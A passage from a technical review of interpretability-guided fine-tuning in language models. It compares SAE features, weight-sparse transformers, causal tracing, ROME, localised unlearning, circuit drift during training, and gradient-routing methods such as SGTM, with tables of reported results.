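This side effect is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular or the gradient along d is zero. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and the root-mean-square cosine between them is at least 0.04. At k = 10, the response to a typical other feature would change by an extra 0.37 times the ordinary update for French. At k = 0, the extra change is only 0.04 times that update, so freezing an SAE direction is much safer than speeding it up.

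Some researchers use SAEs alongside fine-tuning without changing how the weights update. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Gemma model on four tasks and passes its activations through SAEs made for the original model. The SAEs stay fixed, so any change in their features reflects a change in the model. A developer could use this to detect damage to the French feature, but not to prevent it directly. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to guide instruction tuning, to try to reduce the data needed. Choosing examples by their features changes the gradient, while a learning rate can only scale it.

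Other work connects features to the model's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to predict how a feature interacts with parts of the model, including which tokens it makes more likely, and tests the predictions by removing the feature. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose the activations and weights together, so that each weight component corresponds to features it reads or writes. They could change the behaviour of Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by editing these components.

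This is a form of parameter decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices. In a simple version,

W = u₁·v₁ᵀ + u₂·v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is a direction that the component reads and each u is the direction that it writes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a language model in a related way and then edits its parameters by hand to change the algorithm it uses. Components in the attention layers usually span several attention heads, so the architecture's own divisions would be a poor guide to which weights work together.

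Unlike an SAE feature, a component has weights, so it can have a learning rate. If a developer trains only u₁, at rate η₁, then W changes by

−η₁·G·v₁·v₁ᵀ

This is the same kind of update as for an SAE direction, with v₁ in place of d. It also changes the output for any other input that overlaps with v₁. Decomposition can give a concept its own adjustable weights, but it doesn't remove interference between concepts whose read directions overlap.

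### Training with very few weights

Another approach is to train the model so that each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and, after each AdamW step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. They kept fewer entries as training went on, and their sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in a thousand.

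To find which parts of a model perform a task, researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss on that task below a target. Across 20 simple tasks, the remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with similar overall loss.

One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In the model's first layers, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type to the end of the text. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Raising the learning rate on all 41 would also speed up changes in 32 that this task doesn't need. Raising it on only the nine would be more precise, though other tasks may use them too. Gao and colleagues found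 that some, but not all, of the circuit's units were exactly monosemantic across the training text.

The training method also links weights that would otherwise be independent. Each matrix keeps a fixed number of nonzero entries, so if a higher learning rate makes one weight larger, another could fall below the cutoff and be set to zero. A developer fine-tuning such a model would probably need to lock in which weights can be nonzero first.

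A learning rate acts on weights, so it matters whether individual weights have a single function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded which of the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the affected words were mostly related to speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

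They then tested the rule on new text. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on ten separate samples of text.

| Model | Training text | Weights that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
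| Another sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | Mixed text | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison, and the sparse one had about six times the share of weights that passed. But passing does not make a weight monosemantic, since a rule could cover up to half of all positions in the text. A weight could also fail because the language model didn't find a good rule. Even so, the dense results suggest that a developer who picks single weights in an ordinary model will rarely find one with a simple function.

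Sparse models are unlikely to replace ordinary ones soon. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but worsened predictions. Gao and colleagues describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run. They had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations. This could help explain a dense model, but would leave its weights as entangled as before.

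### Suppressing a concept in neurons and in SAE features

Fereidouni and colleagues compared how selectively researchers can suppress a concept in a model's own units and in SAE features. They measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on the other concepts.

One method sets the units most active for a concept to zero. Another, called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), estimates the probability π that a unit's current activation came from the target concept and multiplies the activation by 1 − π. If the target concept is sports news, and a unit's activation is typically 50 for sports news and 90 for business news, APP suppresses the unit at 50 and leaves it nearly unchanged at 90.

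The table gives the scores in percentage points for Gemma-2-2B and one of its SAEs, which has about 65,000 features.

| Concepts | APP, model's units | APP, SAE features | Set to zero, model's units | Set to zero, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 0 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 60.1 | 9.6 | 60.2 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 23.1 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 11.3 | 39.9 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
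| Named entities | 7.9 | 50.7 | 13.4 | 38.2 |

Across four SAEs and two measures of selectivity, APP worked better on SAE features than on the model's units in 38 of 40 comparisons, while setting activations to zero did so in only 19 of 40. Accuracy could also make zeroing look more selective than it was. On news topics, zeroing lowered accuracy on the target topic by 60.2 points more than on other topics, but lowered the model's confidence in the target topic by only 0.6 points more.

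Setting units to zero also damaged the model's general predictions much more than APP did. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 11 to 24 when the zeroed units were the model's own and by 2 to 5 when they were in this SAE. APP raised it by less than 0.6 in both cases.

These results favour SAE features for picking out concepts but are less encouraging for local learning rates. APP works well because it treats the same unit differently depending on its activation, but a local learning rate multiplies the unit's updates by the same factor k whichever concept activated it. The experiment also suppressed activations while the model was running and trained no weights. The concepts came from short lists of 4 to 14 categories, so a unit that separates sports from business might still mix sports with hundreds of things that weren't on the list.

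### Does monosemanticity make a network worse?

If monosemantic neurons make local learning rates more precise, a developer might want to train a model to have more of them. Researchers disagree about what the downsides would be.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, propose that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They point out that switching off a French neuron does less harm in a larger model. But a larger model also has more neurons that could do the same job, so the harm could be smaller even if its French neurons were just as monosemantic.

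To test the idea, they trained networks to rely less on monosemantic neurons. They scored a neuron's activation z by

(z − mean)² / variance

where the mean and variance come from the neuron's earlier activations. During training, they replaced the highest-scoring activation with its mean and reversed its gradient, which pushes the neuron to respond less strongly next time. On GLUE, a set of language tasks, this raised the average score of BERT, an older language model, from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 with extra tuning. In image classifiers with 28 to 88 million weights, the gains were at most 0.3 percentage points.

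The experiment gives only weak support to the proposed explanation. The score measures how unusual an activation is, not what it means. If a neuron outputs 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, its score when active is 99, whether that 1% contains one concept or ten. The measured effect was also tiny. In the largest image classifier, an update lowered the score by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. A simpler method raised the score in that classifier but still slightly improved BERT's GLUE average, to 79.8. The gains may therefore have come from disturbing the neurons during training, much as other kinds of noise can help.

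In *Learning Towards Emergence*, a follow-up by the same group, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) give better evidence on the effect of model size. They sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared each neuron's scores on the kind of text that activated it most with its scores on all text. The difference was smaller in larger models on all three datasets. They also inhibited monosemantic neurons while pretraining models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and reported that this was effective.

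*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) did not find a consistent link between monosemanticity and model size. It used a different indirect measure, the size of a neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its bias. By this measure, the Pythia model with 410 million weights was more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, but the one with 1 billion was less monosemantic than the one with 1.4 billion. The larger GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than GPT-2 medium. Yan and colleagues also found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, increased the measure in GPT-2's early layers. They argue that monosemanticity should be encouraged.

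For Llama models, which have no biases, they instead used cosines to measure how different the activations were for different inputs. This measure cannot show whether a concept has its own neuron. Suppose two concepts each have their own neuron, with activations a and b. Changing these activations to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 makes both neurons polysemantic but leaves every cosine between activation vectors the same.

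Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found that more monosemantic features can improve performance when data is noisy. They trained an image network without labels, froze it, and then trained a simple classifier on its features using some wrong labels. They compared ordinary features with those from an SAE and from a network trained to have only non-negative outputs, which makes its features sparser. The table shows accuracy on clean test images from 100 classes.

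| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 63.8% |
| 60% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |

The non-negative method also helped when examples were scarce. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole network on a tenth of the training images, the method raised test accuracy from 49.2% to 52.9% and lowered training accuracy from 88.5% to 83.6%, so the network was overfitting less. With all the images, it raised test accuracy by only half a point.

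However, these features were far from monosemantic. Among the images that activated a feature, the share from the most common class averaged 1.0% for ordinary features (about what chance would give with 100 classes), 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for the non-negative network. Both methods also made the features sparser, which could reduce overfitting by itself, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of monosemanticity.

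Their language-model results were mixed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, and with a version that makes the updates sparser. After training on film reviews, the average score for harmful answers was 7.9 with ordinary LoRA and 3.5 with the sparse version, compared with 4.8 before fine-tuning. After training on general instructions, the scores were 6.1 and 6.0.

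The apparent disagreement about how monosemanticity affects performance may be partly due to different test conditions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a toy network to compress 40 concepts into 20 numbers. With clean data, classification accuracy was 58% when the concepts shared dimensions and 50% when the network kept 20 concepts separate and dropped the rest. With 90% of labels wrong, accuracy was 26% with sharing and 31% without. Sharing lets a small network represent more concepts but makes the classifier more vulnerable to noise.

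A wider network could keep more concepts separate without dropping any, but it would take more compute to run. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192, and the smaller layer reproduced the outputs with a normalised squared error of only 0.078. A developer who wants neurons with separate meanings may therefore need several times as many of them for a similar result.

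## Can a concept's weights be found in a trained model and updated alone?

Most developers work with an ordinary model whose neurons mix concepts. To target one concept, they must first find the weights that hold it, a step researchers call localisation. They then usually train only those weights, using a gradient mask to block updates to the rest.

### How researchers locate a concept

The most direct test is to switch off a neuron and see how the output changes, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the French neuron. This is slow when there are many candidates. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers, the layers that contain the kind of neuron discussed so far.

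Gradient attribution is faster, because a single backward pass gives the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to every neuron's activation. But a single gradient can be misleading. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 2, and then levels off. If the activation is 5, the gradient is close to zero, although switching the neuron off would lower the probability by 0.7. The integrated gradients method raises the activation from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the changes the gradients predict, which gives the correct total of 0.7 in this example.

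In 2022, Damai Dai, Li Dong and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to a model's answer about a particular fact, which they called knowledge neurons. Suppressing or amplifying these neurons changed how strongly the model expressed the fact, without any fine-tuning. Later researchers looked for neurons that hold data a model should forget. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most of this work used models like BERT, which fill in blanks, and that few researchers have checked whether it applies to models that write text from left to right.

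Causal tracing is a method for finding the activations that carry a fact through a model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original activations at one place in the model. If this raised the probability to 0.5, those activations would have restored 54% of the lost probability.

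Circuit discovery also maps the connections between parts of a model. It replaces the signal one part sends to another with the signal from a different prompt. If the output changes by more than a set threshold, the connection belongs to the circuit.

Nobody has an independent record of where an ordinary model stores a fact, so comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out. A developer would learn more by checking whether training the located weights works better than training other weights.

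### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Kevin Meng, together with Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, introduced causal tracing in 2022, along with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Tracing pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the words that name the subject. ROME changes a fact by editing the outgoing weights W of one such layer. Let k be the activations of the layer's neurons on the subject, v the output that would produce the new answer, and C the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of other text. The edit is

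W ← W + (v − Wk)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the change small for activations that are common in other text.

ROME targets a direction in one layer rather than a small set of neurons. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, W has 67 million entries, and the edit generally changes nearly all of them. The tracing evidence also does not fully support choosing a single layer. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that tracing restored ten layers at once and did not single out any one of them.

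Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact helps choose which layer to edit. They measured the tracing effect at different layers for 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The location tracing gave for a fact barely predicted where edits would work best. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

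The weakness of this test was that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer but the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts, with four methods that included ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or of five. In these tests the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

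They suggest this happens because each layer adds to a shared hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The study compared only whole layers, so the choice of neurons within a layer could still matter.

### Unlearning in the right and the wrong neurons

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning, treating each neuron's outgoing weights as a unit. They used 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, and the model was to forget a tenth of them.

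The researchers first compared three localisation methods with choosing neurons at random. Each method selected 10% of the neurons, and the researchers trained only those neurons' outgoing weights to make the old answers less likely. The first method selects neurons that contribute strongly to the answers. The other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients from both the answers to forget and the answers to keep, so their selection also depends partly on what else a neuron does.

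To compare the results fairly, the researchers mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measured how much of each kind of answer the model could still complete. The trade-off score in the table is higher when the model forgets more for the same retention. The forgetting score describes the model when it has lost 5% of its general usefulness, and values closer to zero are better. Before unlearning, the forgetting score was about −20 for Llama and −21 for OLMo.

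| Choice of neurons | Llama-3.1-8B, trade-off | Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting | OLMo-2-7B, trade-off | OLMo-2-7B, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Strong contribution | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random choice did best in every column. WAGLE originally scored individual weights instead of neurons, so Lee and colleagues also tested it that way, and random choice still did better.

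The localisation methods might have picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, the researchers decided in advance where the model would store the facts. They fine-tuned it on the answers to keep, chose 10% of the neurons at random, and taught it the remaining answers by training only those neurons' outgoing weights. Then they made it unlearn those answers, either in the same neurons or in a different 10%.

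Updating the right neurons instead of the wrong ones made almost no difference. With one unlearning method on Llama, the trade-off score was 0.619 in the right neurons and 0.625 in the wrong ones. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two scores, none of the 16 differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. The researchers also trained the MLP layers directly to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never learned the facts, and updating the wrong neurons worked about as well as updating the right ones.

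Training can lower an old answer's score by changing a neuron that didn't store the fact. Suppose neurons A and B are both active at strength 1 on a question, and A adds 3 to the old answer's score while B adds nothing. Training only A can reduce its contribution from 3 to 0, and training only B can reduce its contribution from 0 to −3. Either way, the total is 0. But if another question activates B at strength 1 and doesn't activate A, training B also lowers that answer's score by 3 on that question. The side effects depend on what else activates the trained neuron, not on which neuron stored the fact.

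Lee and colleagues chose the storage neurons at random, so those neurons were no more monosemantic than any others, and training them had no obvious advantage. The 10% they chose came to about 46,000 neurons in Llama. The result is strong evidence that storage location alone doesn't make an update selective, but it provides little evidence about using local learning rates to train a small group of neurons that respond to only one concept. Lee and colleagues also caution that facts learned through ordinary training of all the weights might behave differently.

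Where a concept is stored may matter more for removing it permanently than for updating it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found hundreds of sets of weights in two open models that each encode a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these weights and mostly suppressed their effect while the model was running. Directly removing the weights deleted the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. Suppressed knowledge can return. For example, if neuron B cancels neuron A, a prompt that activates A without B can bring the old answer back. That risk may be acceptable when a developer is updating the name of a president, but not when they are deleting someone's home address.

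### Choosing weights by what the update would do

A developer can ask what would happen if they trained each neuron, instead of asking where a fact is stored. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, first showed that the two questions can have different answers. They taught Qwen2.5-7B invented facts through either its own weights or added LoRA matrices, then tried to remove each fact through both. Their localisation score ranked a true storage place above a false one 98% of the time. But removal worked better through the place that stored the fact for only 17 of 36 facts, because LoRA worked better for 35 of them. The experiment compared two very different ways of training a model, so it doesn't show that the choice between similar neurons is equally unrelated to storage.

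They then scored each neuron's outgoing weights by the predicted effect of the planned update:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R the predicted damage to knowledge the model should keep, P the predicted damage to specially protected behaviour, and N the predicted change on neutral text. A small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each prediction is the neuron's planned weight changes multiplied by the gradients of a test loss. The score therefore reflects how much the neuron matters both to the concept and to everything else.

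The sets of neurons this score picked for two common unlearning objectives shared only about a quarter of their members, so the best neurons to train may depend on the training method as well as the concept.

The researchers tested the method on facts about invented authors, training about six million weights, which in Llama 3 8B are the outgoing weights of roughly 1,500 neurons. They calculated the final score by subtracting damage from forgetting. Their method beat WAGLE by 0.14 and 0.30 under the two objectives, but beat random choice by only 0.005 and 0.007. Because these figures combine results from separate sets of runs, the small gaps between the method and random choice mean little. Random choice again did better than WAGLE and MemFlex, with far fewer neurons than Lee and colleagues used.

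Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, report more success with broader topics. They wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one hazardous and one harmless, and swapped activations between them to find the parts of the model that cause hazardous answers. They then trained a small share of the weights in those parts, using projection to keep the updates away from directions that matter for general abilities.

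In Qwen3-8B, training 1% of the weights lowered accuracy on questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks from 62.1% to 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Training 5% lowered accuracy to 38.8%, but the model kept only 91.8% of its general performance. Training the whole model by a simpler method lowered accuracy to 39.8%, and the model kept 87.4%.

That last comparison cannot separate the benefit of finding the right weights from that of training fewer weights, or from the effect of projection. The causal effect was also fairly spread out. The most important fifth of the model's parts accounted for 58% of it, so any small selection would miss much of the effect.

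### Circuits that move during training

Even a perfect map of a concept's weights could go out of date as soon as training begins. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic, judging sentiment and choosing the right pronoun, while also training them to keep their ability to answer a science quiz. At regular intervals, they extracted the task's circuit again and added up how much the importance of each connection had changed since the start.

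The circuits moved in every task, even when the researchers used only examples the model had already answered correctly. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning replaces the very broad goals of pretraining with a few narrow ones, so the best arrangement of weights changes. Competition between tasks may also contribute. If two tasks pull the same part of the model in different directions, one may shift to other parts. In Mistral-7B, the movement in attention layers rose from 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ as the share of conflicting parts rose from 6% to 16%. However, most runs with more conflict also involved more tasks, which could also have increased the movement.

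Circuits for factual knowledge moved less than circuits for skills. The table compares two factual tasks with two skills. One skill is induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Task | Movement in attention layers | Movement in MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
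| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Factual tasks rely more on MLP layers, while these skills rely mostly on attention. Chen and colleagues think MLP layers retain what they store because they have many more weights, about four times as many as the attention layers in Mistral-7B. This is plausible, but the experiments don't separate the effect of size from other differences between the two kinds of layer.

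To test whether localisation helps, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways: training all its components, only the 800 components in the circuit they had located before training, or 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP components. On arithmetic, training the located components was clearly better than training all components but no better than training random ones. The circuit moved more in both restricted versions than in ordinary fine-tuning.

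They attribute this to the original circuit containing only some of the components that the task will need later. Freezing the rest blocks changes that ordinary training would have made. Restricting training to any 800 components may still help by making it easier to train two tasks together.

Chen and colleagues expected localisation to work better for facts, because the circuits for facts move less. They tested this by making the model unlearn either the induction skill or biology questions from a test of hazardous knowledge. In the table, forgetting is one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention is accuracy on the science quiz.

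| Components trained | Biology, forgetting | Biology, retention | Induction, forgetting | Induction, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| 800 random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| 800 located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For biology, the located components beat the random ones by 0.020 on forgetting and 0.016 on retention. For induction, the gaps were only 0.003 and 0.008. This fits the prediction, but the advantage for biology is modest. The biology questions have four options, so a model that guesses would score 0.75 on forgetting, and all three versions were close to that. The science quiz also has four options, and the models that unlearned induction scored little more on it than the 0.25 expected from guessing. In the biology test, training everything also preserved slightly more of the quiz score than training the located components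 did.

Each component in the experiment is a whole matrix, either one of the four in an attention head or one of those in an MLP layer, so the results are less informative about neurons than the name for the units might suggest. The 800 components were about a fifth of the total. One MLP matrix in Mistral-7B has about 59 million weights, with one set for each of 14,336 neurons. The importance of the French neuron's matrix could therefore change while the neuron kept its function, or stay the same even if the neuron lost it.

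Chen and colleagues also tried locating more components. They report that training located components began to outperform training randomly chosen ones at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but by then they were training nearly 80% of the total. Arithmetic accuracy in this test was between 0.71 and 0.76 for both located and random components, so the evidence for a real difference is weak.

Accuracy improved on both arithmetic and the quiz when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the circuit from the result, and then trained only that circuit in the original model. This supports their explanation, but a developer would have to do the full training once just to find out where to train. Gradients might predict the right circuit with less computation, because they indicate how training is about to change the weights. In one comparison on the pronoun task, a circuit found with gradients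 changed less during training and reached an accuracy of 0.91, against 0.88 and 0.84 for circuits found by two other methods.

### Searching again during training

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* presents TRuST, a method that searches for a concept's weights again after every training step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, it searches only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture.

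At each step, TRuST remeasures how strongly each weight affects the match between the image and the concept's name. It selects the weights whose gradient sizes are more than two standard deviations above average and masks the rest. It trains the selected weights with a loss that weakens their influence on the concept and penalises changes to other concepts.

The table compares TRuST with SalUn, an earlier method that selects its weights once, before training. The aim was to stop the model from producing nude images. The last row gives the change in FID, a measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones.

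| Measure | Original model | SalUn | TRuST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a fixed set of unsafe prompts | 17.9% | 2.0% | 0.11% |
| Success of prompts optimised against the model | 79.7% | 32.0% | 1.18% |
| Change in FID on harmless prompts | 0 | 27.3 | 0.016 |

TRuST did much better than SalUn, but it uses a different loss and selection rule as well as searching repeatedly. To isolate the effect of repeated searching, the researchers built a version of SalUn that recomputes its selection at every step. This version needed 900 steps instead of 1,300 and did less damage to related concepts, but it took six hours instead of two because each search takes time. TRuST needed 100 steps and about 43 minutes. Repeated searching therefore helped, but most of the improvement came from the other changes.

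Two further tests show that even an up-to-date selection can fail to isolate a concept. The researchers located 23 "concept neurons" for Van Gogh's style and 14 for dogs, and switched them off without any training. These sets are surprisingly small, since each "neuron" here is a single weight and these layers have millions. Switching off the Van Gogh set removed the style but also damaged unrelated images, such as a realistic picture of a man, so those weights also served other concepts. The model could still draw dogs with the dog set switched off, so that set held only part of the concept.

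In the other test, TRuST was trained to forget dogs without the part of the loss that protects other concepts. Images of cats also got worse, but images of mountains and rocks did not. Because the mask alone did not separate the two similar concepts, much of the protection had to come from extra training data about what to keep, as in replay.

The evidence that searching again helps is weaker for language models. Qian and colleagues let their method replace up to 10% of its selected neurons at step 160 of 200. If a short trial looked promising, the method trained several versions to the end, always including one with the original neurons, and kept the version with the best final score. This procedure cannot do worse than keeping the original neurons, yet the average gains on the invented-author facts were only 0.002 and 0.005 under the two objectives.

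In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) repeat the search less often, once for each new deletion request. They switch off each layer in turn, measure the change in loss, and train the layers that matter most. They argue against training a small fixed set of weights, because knowledge elsewhere in the model would survive and could become active again. A wider selection removes more of the concept, but it is less precise because it includes more weights that other concepts use.

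### Rates between zero and full

All of these localised training experiments trained the selected weights and froze the rest, so they provide no direct evidence on graded rates, such as giving a concept's neurons ten times the learning rate of the others.

A graded learning rate could avoid one problem with masks. If a circuit has to move into weights outside the selection, a mask prevents it, while training those weights at a tenth of the usual rate would only slow it down. A good test would add a version of Chen and colleagues' experiment that trains the 800 located components at the full rate and everything else at a tenth of it.

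The disadvantage is that the many unselected weights keep moving. Under Adam, weights tend to take steps of similar size. If a developer selects 1% of the weights and trains them ten times as fast as the rest, the selected weights account for only about half of the total squared movement. The French neuron in a model like GPT-2 small would have about one eighty-thousandth of the weights. At ten times the usual rate, it would account for about 0.1% of the squared movement, and reaching half would require about 280 times the usual rate. A tenfold rate could still make that neuron learn faster, but it would do almost nothing to stop the fine-tuning data from changing the rest of the model.

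## What changes when a concept is trained into known weights?

A developer who controls a model's training can decide in advance where it stores a concept, instead of searching for the weights afterwards. This takes a learning rate that depends on the training example as well as on the weight. For example n, the update is

w_i ← w_i − η·k_i(n)·g_i(n)

Suppose the developer reserves some weights for French. Then k_i(n) is 0 when example n is in French and w_i is not reserved, and 1 otherwise, so French text can change only the reserved weights. A local learning rate that is the same for every example cannot do this.

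### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general version of this idea. The network computes its output as usual, but during backpropagation the training code multiplies the gradients at chosen activations by a mask that depends on the example. The mask values are usually 0 or 1, but other values are possible.

In a small test, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt the images. The researchers used the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to train only the other 16, with a penalty that encouraged the two halves to specialise. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could rebuild the digits 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training doesn't produce this separation. When the researchers trained an ordinary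 network on only one group of digits, its 32 numbers still held enough information to rebuild the other group.

They also tried this with a single word, "California". In a language model with 303 million weights, they blocked the gradient to all but one number of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18 whenever "California" was the next word. After training, adding to that number made the model write about California. But the words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", whose gradients had not been restricted this way. Speeding up learning in the weights behind that number would therefore probably affect more than what the model learns about California.

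One method for removing knowledge adds new neurons to a model, routes the target text to them during training, and deletes them at the end. On chosen words in the target text, it also lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in the same layers, in some cases below zero. The method was tested on a model with 28 million weights, and the target was children's stories that mention trees, forests or woodland. When some of these stories were unlabelled, routing removed more knowledge than data filtering, which means training a new model without the labelled stories. When all of them were labelled, the filtered model was more resistant to relearning. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, more so as the amount of routed text increased.

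A larger test showed that the rest of a model can come to depend heavily on the reserved neurons. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the removal at first harmed general ability more than virology. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on web text for 32 steps and retrained it briefly on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on virology text but only 0.03 above it on web text.

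### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). SGTM computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero before the optimiser uses them. By contrast, masking the gradient at a neuron's activation stops its incoming weights from changing, but not its outgoing weights. It also blocks part of the gradient signal to earlier layers, which disturbs the training of weights it was not meant to affect.

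The researchers first reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. Reserving a neuron includes reserving its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias. They then divide the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Change | Active but do not change |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Change |
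| Unlabelled | Change | Change |

During training, the researchers switch off the reserved weights on some of the other text, so the model learns to work without them. After training, they remove the topic by setting those weights to zero.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish, about 2% of the model's weights. Training on either language could change the embedding table, because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't.

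They then left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. Data filtering lost much of its effect when it missed even a little, while SGTM's effect faded much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. But SGTM also slowed the learning of English. By the end of training, the SGTM model was only about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through.

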